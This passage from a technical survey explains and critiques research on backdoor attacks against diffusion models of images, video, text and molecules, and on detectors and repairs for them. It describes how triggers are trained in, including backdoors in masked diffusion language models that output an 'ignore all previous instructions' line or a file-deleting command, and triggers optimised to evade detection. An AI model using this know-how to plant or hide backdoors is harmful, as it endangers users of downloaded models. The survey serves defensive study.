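This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages what the trigger adds on its own and what it adds when the other trigger is already there. The text trigger's credit, $\phi_T$, follows the same rule, and the two credits add up to the total effect. A second measure, the interaction, is positive if the triggers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects:

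$$\mathcal I = v_{IT} - v_I - v_T + v_0$$

Wang and colleagues use "backdoor modality collapse" to mean that an attacker trains triggers into several kinds of input, but only some of the triggers control the backdoor. They found it in all 18 settings. The text trigger's credit ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the picture trigger's from 0.004 to 0.14. The interaction between the two was always negative. The table shows the settings with a 5 per cent poison rate. The last three columns, calculated from the published figures, give the rise in score above the clean output.

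| Triggers | Picture credit | Text credit | Interaction | Picture alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box + "mignneko", OR | 0.006 | 0.974 | −0.009 | 0.010 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| White box + "mignneko", AND | 0.005 | 0.953 | −0.009 | 0.009 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Glasses + "anonymous", OR | 0.120 | 0.738 | −0.217 | 0.229 | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| Glasses + "anonymous", AND | 0.106 | 0.891 | −0.219 | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
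| Stop sign + "latte coffee", OR | 0.004 | 0.928 | −0.009 | 0.009 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Stop sign + "latte coffee", AND | 0.005 | 1.003 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 1.008 | 1.008 |

The researchers interpret the negative interaction as a sign of redundancy or interference between the triggers. The last columns suggest redundancy, because the text trigger alone brings the output almost all the way to the target and leaves the picture trigger little to add. The glasses achieved 0.229 alone but added only 0.011 to "anonymous", and the interaction is the difference between the two. Adding the second trigger almost never made the result noticeably worse. It helped a little in one setting, with the glasses, OR and a 10 per cent poison rate, where the score rose from 0.82 with the text trigger alone to 0.89 with both.

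#### Why the text trigger wins

The picture triggers do work by themselves. In models trained with only one kind of trigger, picture triggers succeeded 61 to 78 per cent of the time and text triggers 99.6 per cent.

The collapse is easy to understand in the AND version because both triggers appear in every poisoned example, so a model that has learned one gains little by learning the other. The OR version is more surprising because one group of examples contains only the picture trigger, and a model that hasn't learned that trigger gets all of them wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals and that the model discards fine details of the picture as it combines the two inputs.

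The training task may also have favoured the text. A model that only has to copy clean portraits can ignore their captions, so the text input can act as a switch for the backdoor. In real editing, the model needs the text to determine what to change. The experiments cover one model and one kind of picture, so they don't show whether text would also dominate in real editing.

The result means that an attacker can succeed with access to the prompt alone, even if the model was trained with triggers in both inputs. A high success rate with both triggers present may therefore be due to only one of them.

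### The style of a picture as the trigger

A trigger can be the style of the input picture rather than a visible patch. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used styles such as that of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to attack image-to-image generation, in which the model adds noise to the user's picture and then denoises it into a new one. If the input has the trigger style, the model is meant to return a fixed target image.

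Training with the ordinary loss failed to plant this backdoor and damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the correct answer for backdoored examples. If $x_t$ is the noisy version of a styled picture and $i$ the target, both as latents, the loss is

$$\lVert (x_t - i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

The sampler subtracts the denoiser's prediction, so each step removes a little of the current picture and adds a little of the target. When trained with this loss, the model produced the target for every input, including clean ones, because the style is barely visible at high noise levels and the denoiser can't distinguish a triggered picture from a clean one. The researchers solved this by training the backdoor only on the last part of generation, when little noise remains.

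The new answer is still not quite right. The formula for $\hat x_0$ gives $(x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,i)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ as the prediction that leads exactly to the target. Gungnir leaves out the division, so its pull towards the target is about a third as strong as it should be at step 100 of the standard schedule.

This may be one reason the attack's success rate was only 61.5 per cent, at a poison rate of 5 per cent. Three older attacks scored between 90 and 99.5 per cent in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the models' limited ability to reproduce a style, and report a significant improvement when they added a module that controls style.

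However, the backdoor is hard to find. Elijah and TERD, two detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, never detected it, even with 50 triggered pictures. A style has no fixed pattern for them to reconstruct. When the trigger was a pattern in the noise, Elijah caught at least 98 per cent of cases.

The backdoor also activates when a user asks for the trigger style in a prompt, without supplying a picture. This gives the attacker another way to activate it, but anyone who asks for a Van Gogh could do so by accident. The paper doesn't report how often other styles mistakenly activate the backdoor.

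### Backdoors in learned representations

Some diffusion models are used mainly to describe pictures, through internal features that the network learns by removing noise. A developer can use these features for other tasks, such as training a classifier. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model of this kind. The trigger is a small patch in the bottom-right corner, and the target is a fixed picture, such as an orange hat.

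The model cuts each picture into patches of 768 numbers and compresses each patch to 48 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which patches vary most. It adds noise to this compressed code, and a transformer learns to recover the clean picture. For a poisoned picture, the attacker shifts the code $Z_P$ to match the target's code $Z_T$:

$$Z_a = Z_P + (Z_T - Z_P) = Z_T$$

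The loss has three parts. The first keeps the shifted code close to the target's, the second compares the output with the target pixel by pixel, and the third spreads the features of different pictures apart so that the poisoned ones don't stand out.

As printed, these formulas must omit something that the researchers' program does. After the shift, the code is the same whatever the trigger was, so the trigger never reaches the network, and the first part of the loss is zero apart from any difference in the added noise. Yet when the researchers left this part out, the success rate fell from 94.7 to 62.2 per cent. It is unclear how the model learns to recognise the trigger.

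At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the attack succeeded 87 to 95 per cent of the time across five combinations of datasets, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The generated targets were much less exact. Their MSE was between 0.08 and 0.18, lower than that of BadDiffusion and TrojDiff on the same architecture, but those two attacks produced near-perfect copies on their own models. At a poison rate of 50 per cent, the MSE fell to 0.03. The success rate again depended on the sampler, at 92 per cent with DDPM and 72 per cent with DDIM.

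### Video

In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted prompt triggers in two text-to-video models. Like the simplest prompt attacks on image models, their attack used ordinary training on false pairs, each made up of a caption containing the trigger and a video containing the target.

With video, the attacker can also spread the target over time. In one version, two halves of an insult appear in different frames, so no single frame contains the whole word. In another, a billboard in the background gradually changes its message. In the third, the whole scene slowly becomes disturbing. The rest of the video still follows the prompt, which rarely says how the background should change.

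The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 videos, 200 of them poisoned. People who watched 100 of the triggered videos found the target at these rates:

| Target | LaVie | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word split between frames | 92.3% | 79.5% |
| Changing object | 91.6% | 83.3% |
| Changing style | 90.2% | 93.5% |

A language model that accepts images checked whether each triggered video still showed what the prompt asked for. For LaVie, 73 to 76 per cent did, close to the 78.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. For Open-Sora, 71 to 75 per cent did, compared with 89.6 per cent for the clean model, so the attack reduced the match with the prompt more there. Open-Sora 1.2 combines a transformer with flow matching, so this result is some of the clearest evidence that prompt backdoors work on that kind of generator.

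Spreading the target over time also gets it past checks that look at single frames. GPT-4o detected 2 per cent of the backdoored videos from one frame and 52 per cent from all 16, when instructed to look for harmful content that unfolds over time. Two models built for content moderation detected none.

Wang and colleagues put the total cost of the attack at $6.33, but that figure covers only producing the 200 poisoned videos, not the fine-tuning, which they describe as demanding for models of this size.

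### Words: replacing noise with a mixture of masks and triggers

BadDiffusion's shifted noise requires numbers that can change by small amounts, but words are separate items in a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them.

Masked diffusion language models therefore use a different forward process, which replaces more and more words with a mask symbol until only masks are left. To generate text, the model starts from masks and fills them in over several steps, often many positions at once.

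Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, changed the end point of this process. In their attack, ShadowMask, some words of the target text turn into masks and others into the trigger word. If $a_t$ is the probability that a word is still intact at time $t$, and $\rho$ the trigger's share of the replaced words, each position contains

- the original word with probability $a_t$,
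- the trigger with probability $(1-a_t)\,\rho$,
- a mask with probability $(1-a_t)(1-\rho)$.

Suppose the target has 100 words, $a_t$ is 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.2. On average, 30 words are intact, 14 have become the trigger and 56 are masked. At the end of the process, the text is about 20 triggers and 80 masks, whereas a clean text would be all masks. This altered end point serves the same purpose as the shifted noise in BadDiffusion, because it gives triggered texts their own starting point for generation.

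The loss is the usual one for masked models, extended to the trigger. For a noisy text $z$ and target words $y_\ell$, it is

$$-\,w_t \sum_{\ell\,:\,z_\ell\, \in\, \{\text{mask},\,\text{trigger}\}} \log p_\theta(y_\ell \mid z)$$

where $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the time. The correct answer at every replaced position is the target word itself. There is no correction term, because the sampler overwrites a symbol in one go and has no remainder of the trigger to subtract.

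A masked model normally copies every visible word unchanged, so Cao and colleagues also had to change that rule to let the model replace trigger words. According to their formulas, a user's ordinary sampler would leave the trigger words in place and fill in only the masks around them.

They tested a small model with 139 million parameters and LLaDA, a chat model with 8 billion. In one backdoor, the word "scooted" makes the model write an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. In another, "smirked" makes it write a command that deletes the user's files. They report success rates near 100 per cent with little loss of quality on ordinary inputs. On one dataset, they tried poison rates from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent.

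#### Is data poisoning enough for language models?

Cao and colleagues call simple data poisoning insufficient because it leaves the masking process unchanged. Their attack did much better than a data-only version, but they designed that version themselves because there was no earlier attack to compare with. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead assumes that data poisoning is enough. Its attacker can change only the training data, not the loss, of a model that answers questions about pictures. Data poisoning alone could plausibly work here because the forward process masks only the answer, so a trigger in the picture or question stays intact at every step, as a caption does in an image model.

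*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ShadowMask and a second attack, BadDLM, which also works by changing how training masks the text. Over 40 settings with four models, the average success rate was 95 per cent. The word "Please" was enough to make one code-writing model produce a malicious command. These tests were not independent, because some of the authors developed the attacks.

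The defence uses the model's ability to fill in a word at any position. It masks each word of the prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the answer but is hard to predict from the surrounding words. It found 99.3 per cent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

### Molecules and other graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and both come in a few fixed types. DiGress, a widely used graph diffusion model, adds noise by redrawing these types at random. In the end, the types of the atoms and bonds follow a fixed distribution $m$ that doesn't depend on the original molecule.

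Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, used a small subgraph as the trigger, for example three oxygen atoms joined by triple bonds. They made two changes to the forward process for poisoned molecules. The subgraph stays in place at every step while the rest of the molecule turns into noise, and the rest ends in a different distribution:

$$m_B = (1-s)\,m + s\,m_g$$

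Here $m_g$ is the distribution of types in the poisoned training molecules, and $s$ sets how far the new end point lies from the clean one. The target is any chemically invalid molecule.

| Dataset | Invalid molecules, clean model | Invalid molecules with trigger, 5% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 (up to 9 atoms) | 1% | 100% |
| MOSES (about 20 atoms) | 17% | 87% |
| GuacaMol (up to about 90 atoms) | 15% | 85% |

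Without the trigger, the backdoored models produced about as many valid molecules as the clean ones. The attack's success rates look less impressive for the larger molecules, because the clean model already produces an invalid molecule about one time in six.

Holding the subgraph in place was essential. When the researchers inserted it only once, before adding noise, the success rate was at most 5 per cent for every end distribution they tried. The noise presumably erased the subgraph, just as it erases a pattern stamped on a photograph. (The exact figures are puzzling, though. If success simply means an invalid molecule, the rate for MOSES and GuacaMol should not fall so far below the clean model's 15 to 17 per cent.)

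The altered distribution seems to matter much less. Bringing it closer to the clean one slightly improved the attack, even though this should make triggered and clean starting points harder to tell apart. So the subgraph itself probably sets off the backdoor.

This makes it unclear whether the experiment measures the effect of the backdoor. The formula for the reverse process also holds the subgraph in place, so the finished molecule would contain it, and a molecule with such an impossible group of atoms is invalid whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. Wang and colleagues don't report what a clean model produces under the same conditions. They did try chemically possible triggers on QM9, such as two joined nitrogen atoms, and still got 100 per cent invalid molecules. But they attached these triggers without regard to the rules of chemistry, so the join itself may have made the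 molecules invalid.

The attack also worked on DisCo, a newer graph model with a similar noising process, after the researchers trained the backdoor into it. They note that the attack can't work on graph models that use continuous noise.

### Robot control and sound

Robot movements are continuous numbers, so an attacker could use Gaussian noise with them. But FlowHijack's trigger is in the camera's view, so it doesn't show whether a trigger in the starting noise would work on a robot.

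Sound is also continuous, and BadDiffusion's correction term doesn't depend on whether the numbers describe pixels or sound, so the same construction should in principle work on an audio model. None of these experiments tests that, and Wang, Dai and colleagues name audio as a subject for future work on combined triggers.

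## Do defences made for classifiers work, and what replaces them?

Most classifier defences don't work on diffusion models because they depend on class labels. Researchers instead look for traces of a trigger in the denoiser's noise predictions, in the starting noise, or in how the model processes a prompt. In their developers' tests, these methods catch nearly all early attacks, but they do worse in other researchers' tests and against triggers designed to avoid detection.

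### Searching label by label

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, illustrate the problem with Neural Cleanse, a classifier defence. Suppose a classifier $f$ sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The defender takes clean pictures of dogs and searches for a small pattern $\tau$ that makes the network call them cats:

$$\tau_{\text{cat}} = \arg\min_\tau \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{dogs}} \ell\big(\text{cat},\, f(x+\tau)\big)$$

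Here $\ell$ is the classification loss. The defender then repeats the search for the label "dog" and compares the two patterns. If one pattern is much smaller, its label is probably the target of a backdoor, because the trigger gives the network a shortcut to that label. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, and a trigger like Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel should produce an unusually small pattern.

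A diffusion model has no list of labels to search. Even a CIFAR-10-sized image, with 256 possible levels for each of its 3,072 values, can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, and the defender doesn't know which is the target. The defender also has no clean images of a victim class, because the input is noise. A gradient-based search also has to work back through as many as a thousand denoising steps, as Truong and Le point out.

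### Adding noise to the weights

Another classifier defence, adversarial neuron pruning, assumes that adding the right kind of noise to a backdoored network's weights will make its outputs collapse into the target class. Chou and colleagues tested whether such noise would make a BadDiffusion model generate its target picture. They first had to change how the method scaled the noise, because the original scaling made the gradients explode.

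They measured the MSE between the picture that emerged and the true target, so a lower number means a better reconstruction. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the results over five epochs were:

| Poison rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 20% | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

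The reconstruction improved for three epochs and then failed. The repeated value of 0.106 is apparently the score of a black image, since Chou and colleagues report that the reconstruction turned black. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, doubling the learning rate made the method fail from the start, with the error rising from 0.114 to 0.163. Chou and colleagues call the method unstable. It is even less useful in practice than its best scores suggest, because a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell that they should stop at epoch 3.

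This experiment didn't test pruning itself, which deletes the neurons that carry the backdoor. Pruning probably has a better chance against some attacks than others, since Lin and colleagues found a few such neurons in a BadDiffusion model but not in one backdoored through DreamBooth.

### Clipping values during generation

Chou and colleagues found a more promising defence by accident. At every step, the denoiser's prediction implies a guess $\hat x_0$ at the finished picture. Real pixel values lie between −1 and 1, so the sampler can cut off anything outside that range before using the guess:

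$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t + b_t\,\mathrm{clip}(\hat x_0) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are positive weights that follow from the noise schedule. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, which must be a slip.) Without the clipping, this is the ordinary DDPM update in another form. The following results are for CIFAR-10 models with the grey square as the trigger:

| Poison rate | Hat: MSE without clipping | Hat: MSE with clipping | Corner: MSE without clipping | Corner: MSE with clipping |
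|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001 | 0.109 | 0.00015 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 0.101 | 0.00002 | 0.039 |
| 70% | 0.00001 | 0.096 | 0.00001 | 0.027 |

Clipping stopped the model from copying its target exactly and hardly affected ordinary pictures, whose FID changed by at most 0.65 at poison rates up to 70 per cent. But the triggered outputs still partly resembled the target. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.33 against the corner pattern at a 20 per cent poison rate and 0.59 at 70 per cent, compared with 0.07 for a clean model with clipping.

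#### Why clipping depends on the sampler

Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and steers the model back to normal generation, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The correction term offers a possible explanation. Suppose a BadDiffusion denoiser makes a perfect prediction, and write $s$ for $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the share of image remaining. Putting the prediction into the formula for $\hat x_0$ gives approximately

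$$\hat x_0 = y + \frac{(1-s)^2}{2s}\,r$$

where $y$ is the target and $r$ the stamped picture. The guess contains nearly 80 times $r$ at step 1,000, 0.9 times $r$ at step 500 and 0.05 times $r$ at step 250. The attack therefore relies on early guesses far outside the normal range, and clipping cuts off most of that excess.

For the deterministic samplers that VillanDiffusion targets, the correction is twice as large, and the same calculation gives

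$$\hat x_0 = y - (1-s)\,r$$

This never goes beyond −2 or 2, so clipping should interfere much less.

When Chou and colleagues applied clipping to VillanDiffusion models, most samplers still produced the backdoor target. The FID of ordinary images stayed stable with the original DDPM sampler but rose sharply with the others. This damage may depend on what they clipped. The paper describes clipping each "latent". If that means the noisy image rather than the model's prediction, clipping would alter about a third of the values in ordinary Gaussian noise.

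### Recovering the trigger from the noise predictions

BadDiffusion plants a noise trigger by training the model to add a multiple of the trigger to its predictions, so a defender can look for a pattern that reappears in the output when added to the input. This search replaces the one used for classifiers, which looks for a pattern that forces a label, and it doesn't require knowing the target.

An and colleagues look only at the first denoising step, $t=T$, where the input is practically pure noise. Their method, Elijah, searches for

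$$\tau = \arg\min_\tau \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\right\rVert$$

Averaging over many noise patterns cancels the ordinary noise and leaves what $\tau$ adds to the prediction. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and found that 0.5 worked best, which is the value BadDiffusion's formula gives for the last step of the forward process.

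The defender then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures, and measures how much they differ from each other and how noisy they look. A backdoored model should keep producing the same target, while a strange pattern usually makes a clean model produce poor pictures. A small classifier combines the two measurements. If the defender has only clean models to learn from, a threshold on one measurement can replace the classifier.

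An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They trained its classifier on models backdoored with attacks other than the one being tested. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for TrojDiff and 100 per cent for the other two. The trigger pattern that Elijah recovered often looked different from the real one but still set off the backdoor.

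#### Removing the backdoor

The recovered trigger can also help repair the model. An and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the denoiser, $\epsilon_f$, and train the original to respond to triggered noise as the copy responds to ordinary noise:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\rVert + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(\epsilon,T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\rVert$$

The second term preserves the response to ordinary noise. Training on these two terms disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but the search then found another pattern that still produced the target. Adding the ordinary training loss fixed this. The attack success rate fell to zero or nearly zero, and FID rose by 3 per cent on average, but by 17 per cent for some kinds of model.

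By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean data left the backdoor almost fully effective. Unlike a classifier, a backdoored diffusion model can supply its own clean training data, because it still generates good images from ordinary noise. The repair worked as well with those images as with real ones.

### Cancelling the unknown correction

A defender who doesn't know which attack was used doesn't know the right $\lambda$ either. At the first denoising step it is about 0.5 for BadDiffusion, but zero for TrojDiff, whose special sampler removes the trigger, and about 1 for VillanDiffusion's deterministic version. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoid having to choose. They write all three attacks in one form, in which a backdoored denoiser's error $\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ is some unknown multiple of the trigger. That multiple doesn't depend on the random noise,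 so it disappears when they subtract the errors for two noise patterns:

$$\big\lVert \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1\big) - \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2\big)\big\rVert - \lambda\,\lVert r\rVert$$

The search looks for an $r$ that makes this small. The last term rewards larger patterns so that the search doesn't return an empty one. Here $\lambda$ is just a weight.

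The defender would need the target picture to build the noisy image $x_t$, but the target is unknown. Mo and colleagues first replace it with random noise, at steps so close to the end of the forward process that the target has almost vanished. This gives a rough trigger. They then generate a picture from that trigger in ten steps and use the picture as the target to refine the trigger. The whole search took 11 to 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models from scratch.

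Mo and colleagues decide whether a model has a backdoor by measuring how far the recovered trigger would shift the distribution of each value in the starting noise. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a large average shift, and a small patch gives a shift that varies a lot across the image. If the search finds almost no shift, the model is probably clean. Because this test doesn't need generated pictures, it avoids a weakness in Elijah, which relies on triggered pictures looking alike and could miss a target such as TrojDiff's varied horses.

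#### Conflicting results for Elijah

Mo and colleagues report that TERD classified every model correctly. Elijah did far worse in their tests than in its developers' own:

| Attack | Elijah: clean models recognised | Elijah: backdoored models recognised | TERD: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% | 100% |

In the TrojDiff test, Elijah classified every model as backdoored. This may be partly because Mo and colleagues trained its classifier on only one combination of trigger and target from BadDiffusion, whereas An and colleagues used models from several attacks. But TERD had the same limited training data and made no mistakes, so it seems to generalise better.

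Mo and colleagues blame Elijah's choice of 0.5, which they describe as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But BadDiffusion's own formula gives 0.50, so the choice is correct for that attack and can't explain why Elijah missed half of the BadDiffusion models. It may explain some of the difference for TrojDiff, where TERD's recovered triggers had a typical error of 0.08 per value, compared with 0.41 for Elijah's.

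### Using every denoising step

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, kept Elijah's idea but searched over all the denoising steps instead of only the first. For a candidate trigger $\delta$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t(\delta,\epsilon),\,t) - \lambda_t\,\delta\rVert^2$$

at randomly chosen steps. Here $x_t$ is the image that the sampler reaches at step $t$ after starting from noise that contains $\delta$.

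This requires the correct $\lambda_t$ for each step. Since $\lambda_t$ doesn't depend on the trigger, Truong and Le plant a trigger of their own, $\hat\delta$, in a copy of the suspect model and measure how much of it appears in the predictions:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\cdot\hat\delta}{\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2}$$

The values should fit the unknown attack only if the defender's own attack uses the same forward process. Truong and Le tested the method only on BadDiffusion, so both attacks used the same process in their tests.

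The next table shows how often each trigger made a CIFAR-10 model produce the target. A recovered trigger that works as well as the real one gives the defender clear evidence of a backdoor.

| Trigger → target | Real trigger | Recovered by Elijah | Recovered by PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 14 pixels → hat | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Stop sign, 18 pixels → hat | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Heart → hat | 87.5% | 56% | 69% |
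| Tree → hat | 100% | 56% | 87.5% |
| Tree → cat | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| House → cat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning sign → cat | 62.5% | 94% | 100% |

PureDiffusion did at least as well as Elijah every time. The percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 pictures, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. A recovered trigger can work without being accurate. PureDiffusion's version of the smaller stop sign had a typical error of 0.70 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1, yet it produced the hat as often as the real trigger did.

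In their longer paper on the same framework, Truong and Le say that both Elijah and TERD often fail when the poison rate is low or the trigger is complex. But Mo and colleagues report perfect detection by TERD at poison rates as low as 2 per cent. Each team found that its own method worked almost perfectly and its rivals' methods did worse. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that defenders can find simple triggers such as a grey square, but weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an unfamiliar attack.

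### Checking the starting noise

A defender can also check each input before generation. If the trigger is known, this is easy. Mo and colleagues compare how probable the input is as ordinary noise and as noise with the recovered trigger $r$ added. When both have the same spread, the input $x$ is more likely to contain the trigger if

$$r\cdot x > \tfrac12\,\lVert r\rVert^2$$

For a grey square that raises 588 values by 0.5 each, this test would wrongly flag about one ordinary noise pattern in a billion. TERD made no mistakes on 50,000 clean and 50,000 triggered inputs, and each check took less than 0.003 seconds.

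The check in *DisDet* works without a recovered trigger. It sorts the values of the input noise into a histogram with 50 bins, $P_{h(\tilde x)}$, and compares it with the histogram of ordinary noise, $P_{h(x)}$:

$$D(\tilde x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{h(\tilde x)},\, P_{h(x)}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average for ordinary noise, so nearly all clean inputs pass. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.067:

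| Input | Average score | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.031 | 99.8% |
| TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger | 0.183 | 0% |
| BadDiffusion's glasses trigger | 0.269 | 0% |
| Trigger optimised to avoid the check | 0.025 | 99.9% |

The last row comes from the same study, in which the researchers also attacked their own defence. By this measure, their optimised trigger looked slightly more like ordinary noise than real noise did. It still produced a horse 82.0 per cent of the time with DDPM, compared with 90.1 per cent for TrojDiff's visible trigger, and reproduced a Mickey Mouse picture almost every time. A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where, while the denoiser receives the whole image. Passing this check is therefore much easier than making triggered noise truly indistinguishable from ordinary noise, which would also hide the trigger from the model.

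Another input check, UFID, generates several pictures from the same input and compares them. If they are nearly identical, the input probably contains a trigger. (Truong and Le's first paper swaps the names UFID and DisDet, but DisDet's own description shows that DisDet is the method that compares noise distributions.) A backdoor that produces a class of varied pictures should be harder to catch this way.

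#### Attackers who know the defence

Defenders have also tested some of these ways around their defences themselves. An and colleagues added Elijah's repair loss to the attacker's training, and the model no longer learned the backdoor. They also tried leaving the first denoising step clean, because Elijah examines only that step, but this attack failed too. Mo and colleagues tested TERD against fainter triggers. It missed some models when the trigger was very faint (a tenth of its normal strength for TrojDiff), but at that strength the attack also badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures.

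These tests cover only a few simple ways of hiding a trigger. Truong and Le warn that an attacker could bypass TERD's detection by making the trigger resemble normal noise, which is how the optimised trigger bypassed DisDet's check. However, the invisible trigger's poor results in the BackdoorDM benchmark suggest that hiding a trigger can make an attack perform worse.

Elijah and TERD also depend on the trigger being a fixed pattern, which is why they missed Gungnir's style trigger.

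### Defences for prompt triggers

Cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the training data doesn't always stop attacks that use prompt triggers or poisoned training sets. Mo and colleagues left these attacks out of their tests, arguing that such defences would easily stop them. But BadT2I and EvilEdit change the denoiser and leave the text encoder alone, so cleaning the encoder wouldn't stop them. Inspection also fails when the poisoned pictures look right to a person, as Nightshade's do.

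A prompt trigger leaves no pattern in the starting noise, so defenders have to look for other signs of it. According to Truong and Le, the defence T2IShield examines the text encoder and the attention layers. With the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", for example, cross-attention normally makes "dog" and "sofa" affect different areas of the picture. If a trigger makes the model ignore the prompt and draw a single object, the words no longer have separate areas to affect, and their attention maps become unusually similar.

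The strength of this signal depends on the backdoor's target. SemBD, which uses a meaning as its trigger, mostly evaded a detector of this kind because its target was a scene with several objects, which keeps the attention maps different from one another. Backdoors that only add a patch or a style should also be harder to detect this way, since they leave most of the prompt's objects in place.

*Backdoor Sentinel* checks for sudden jumps that a triggered prompt causes in the denoiser's predictions during generation. This check doesn't depend on the prompt words having similar attention maps, so in principle it could expose some backdoors that attention checks miss.

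A simpler defence is to change the prompt slightly before it reaches the model. Replacing look-alike characters with standard ones would remove the Cyrillic "o" used in Rickrolling, and deleting invisible characters would remove BadT2I's zero-width space. Replacing words with synonyms should disrupt a fixed phrase such as "beautiful cat". The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor, but every change risks altering what the user asked for.

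Rewording the prompt can't stop a trigger defined by meaning, such as SemBD's, which still worked with every paraphrase its developers tried in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To disable it, a defender would have to change what the prompt asks for.

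## Who could carry out such an attack, and who could set it off?

Planting a backdoor and setting it off can require different kinds of access. In Gu and colleagues' attack on a traffic-sign classifier, whoever trains the network plants the backdoor, but anyone can set it off by putting a yellow sticker on a sign. A trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise is much harder to deliver, because the user's computer generates that noise.

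### What each attack requires

Pan and colleagues compare attacks by what the attacker must alter: the training data, the training loss or the sampling process. They list BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as altering all three, and BadT2I and Rickrolling as altering the data and the loss. Their own attack, which pairs stamped pictures with false captions, alters only the data.

The mark under "sampling process" for BadDiffusion is misleading. Chou and colleagues write that their sampling algorithm "remains the same as DDPM but differs in the initial sample". Pan and colleagues seem to count a change in the noise distribution as a change in sampling, which would explain the mark. But the difference matters to an attacker, who needs a special sampler to set off TrojDiff's backdoor but not BadDiffusion's. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes BadDiffusion as data poisoning, which leaves out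 the altered loss.

The following table separates the two tasks:

| Attack | To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs | To set it off, someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' classifier attack | Training data | A picture or a real object with the trigger |
| BadDiffusion | Training data and loss | Triggered starting noise, or a damaged picture with the trigger |
| TrojDiff | Training data and training noise | Triggered starting noise and a special sampler |
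| BadT2I | Training data; control of the loss helps | A prompt |
| Rickrolling | Control of the text encoder's training | A prompt |
| EvilEdit | The model's weights | A prompt |
| ControlNet attack | Training data | A guiding image |
| Silent Branding | Training data | Nothing |

### Downloading someone else's model

Most of these attacks assume that a user downloads a model that the attacker has trained or modified. Chou and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people already use models that third parties have modified, such as Waifu Diffusion, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. Truong and Le name Hugging Face and GitHub as places where an attacker could publish a model. They say the attacker could also be an insider or a company that fine-tunes models for others.

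Truong and Le's attack succeeds more than 85 per cent of the time at a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, which they argue makes the threat much more realistic. But in their scenario the attacker does the fine-tuning and can choose any poison rate. A low rate would matter more to an attacker who can only add files to someone else's dataset, and that attacker couldn't supply the altered loss the attack also needs.

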